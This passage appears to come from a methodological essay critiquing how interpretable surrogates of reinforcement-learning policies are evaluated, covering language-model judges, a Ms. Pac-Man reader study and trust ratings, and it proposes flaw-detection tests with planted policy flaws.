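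Comparisons between different types of model also depend on the counting rules. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues count the conditions in an ordinary tree by multiplying the number of leaves by the number of state variables, even though each test uses only one variable. A tree with 128 leaves for the half-cheetah robot, which has 17 state variables, would score 2,176 for conditions alone, although it contains only 127 tests.

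Lopez-Miguel and colleagues supplemented the count with judgments from six language models, which rated each surrogate from 1 to 5 on 15 questions about how well it explains the policy and then chose the better of two surrogates. The researchers withheld the surrogates' returns so that the judges would not favor a surrogate for controlling well. Against ordinary trees, ORCAID won every verdict on seven of nine tasks. On the other two, the verdicts split evenly and the trees had slightly higher ratings. Against Cubist, a rule-based model, ORCAID won every verdict on eight tasks and tied on one.

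This seems to contradict the user studies, in which people found ordinary trees easier than oblique ones. But ORCAID's models were much smaller than the trees on every task except half-cheetah, so the judges may have responded mainly to length. The ratings also seem to depend on what the rules are compared with. On one task, ORCAID's rules averaged 2.6 next to a tree and 3.5 next to Cubist's rules.

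The larger problem is that nobody checked whether a person could use the surrogates, because the judges only rated readability. A language model can process thousands of conditions, while a person might get tired or lose their place, so the two may not find the same surrogates difficult. Six models with similar training may also share biases, in which case their agreement adds little evidence. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues leave a survey of human readers, and a check that the judges agree with people, to future work. Until someone does that check, such ratings are best used to choose which surrogates to test on people.

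### A study with 50 readers

*ReShap* reports a more direct test, which gave each of 50 participants a decision tree distilled from a Ms. Pac-Man network and the input values for four game states. For each state, participants had to work out which action the tree would take. The researchers recorded their answers and response times. At the end, participants rated their trust in the tree from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high).

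The paper concludes that its method preserves "human comprehensibility and trust", but gives little evidence for this. Its appendix charts the answers, response times and trust ratings, but the text gives no success rate, average time or average rating. Participants read only one type of surrogate, so even perfect answers would not show that this tree is easier to read than another model. The methods section also describes a task where participants watch clips of the network and the surrogate and rate their trust in each, but the description of the experiment mentions ratings only for the tree.

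The participants also probably read a different tree from the one the appendix names. That tree begins by testing feature 13, while the questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12, so nobody could have got past its first test. The questions do fit a tree from an earlier paper by Qian and Zhao, who gave the same task to 30 people with training in reinforcement learning. With that tree, the second question takes three comparisons:

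1. Feature 12 is 6,893, which is below the threshold of 14,173.
2. Feature 4 is 765, which is below 2,305.
3. Feature 2 is 6,188, which is below 6,695, so the tree takes action 7.

Qian and Zhao fitted their Ms. Pac-Man trees to 36 selected states, whereas *ReShap* trains on all the states the network visits. If the participants did read the older tree, the study provides no evidence about the newer surrogates.

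Whichever tree participants had, the task tested whether they could follow a few comparisons. Nobody asked them to predict what the network would do, so the task did not show whether they understood it. A participant could answer all four questions correctly even if the network acted differently from the tree in all four states.

The inputs made real understanding even less likely. An image encoder, itself a neural network, condenses four frames of the game into 16 numbers, none with a known meaning such as "distance to the nearest ghost". A reader can follow the tree to action 7 without learning whether Ms. Pac-Man is fleeing or eating. *ReShap* acknowledges this limitation. It also reports asking a language model to explain one of the tree's decisions in terms of the game. The model replied that the agent took action 7 "because feature F13 exceeded its root threshold" and two other features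 fell below theirs, which only repeats the tree's conditions.

The lunar lander task would have allowed a better study, because its inputs are physical quantities. One path in a *ReShap* tree for that task fires the main engine when the craft is descending faster than a threshold and its angular velocity is low enough. A reader can see why slowing the descent makes sense, and would have reason to object if the tree switched the engine off instead.

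### Trust, prediction and finding flaws

A trust rating measures how willing people are to rely on a policy, which is desirable only if the policy is trustworthy. The top rating in *ReShap* means the participant would "fully rely on this model's decisions". A reader who predicts every action correctly and sees that the policy is dangerous should choose the lowest rating, and the explanation would then have succeeded. The misleading explanations in Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail study instead raised trust in an untrustworthy model. Evaluators should therefore report trust separately from correct prediction, and check whether readers trust sound policies more than flawed ones.

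Readers can also predict every action of a policy and still miss its flaws. Almost anyone could say which way the five-node balancing tree of Schilling and colleagues pushes in a given state. But to notice that the cart probably runs off the track eventually, a reader has to think about the effect of hundreds of pushes. Questions about single actions don't test this, so an evaluator can ask where the cart will be after 400 steps.

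None of the three projects tested whether readers can detect a flawed policy. A convincing test would need:

- **Known flaws.** The evaluator plants flaws in some of the policies, such as a Pong agent that watches the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The flawed and sound surrogates should have similar sizes and returns, so that neither gives the answer away.
- **Sound policies in the mix.** A reader who calls every policy flawed will find every flaw. Subtracting the share of sound policies that a reader rejects from the share of flawed ones gives this reader a score of zero.
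- **A comparison group.** Some participants should judge the same policies from video clips and average returns alone. Otherwise, the evaluator cannot tell whether the surrogate helped.
- **Answers that can be checked.** Readers should point to the faulty rule and name a situation in which it causes a failure, which the evaluator can then simulate.
- **Enough readers and enough flaws.** If each person judges one flawed policy, showing that a surrogate raises the detection rate from 50% to 70% takes about 90 people per group, at the 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The test should also include several kinds of flaw, because readers may spot a missing variable more easily than a badly placed threshold.

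The participants should resemble the people who will use the surrogate, and the evaluator should label the inputs with the names those people use at work. If the surrogate is meant to explain a network that stays in control, the evaluator should plant the flaws in the network before distilling it, so that the test also counts flaws that the surrogate leaves out.
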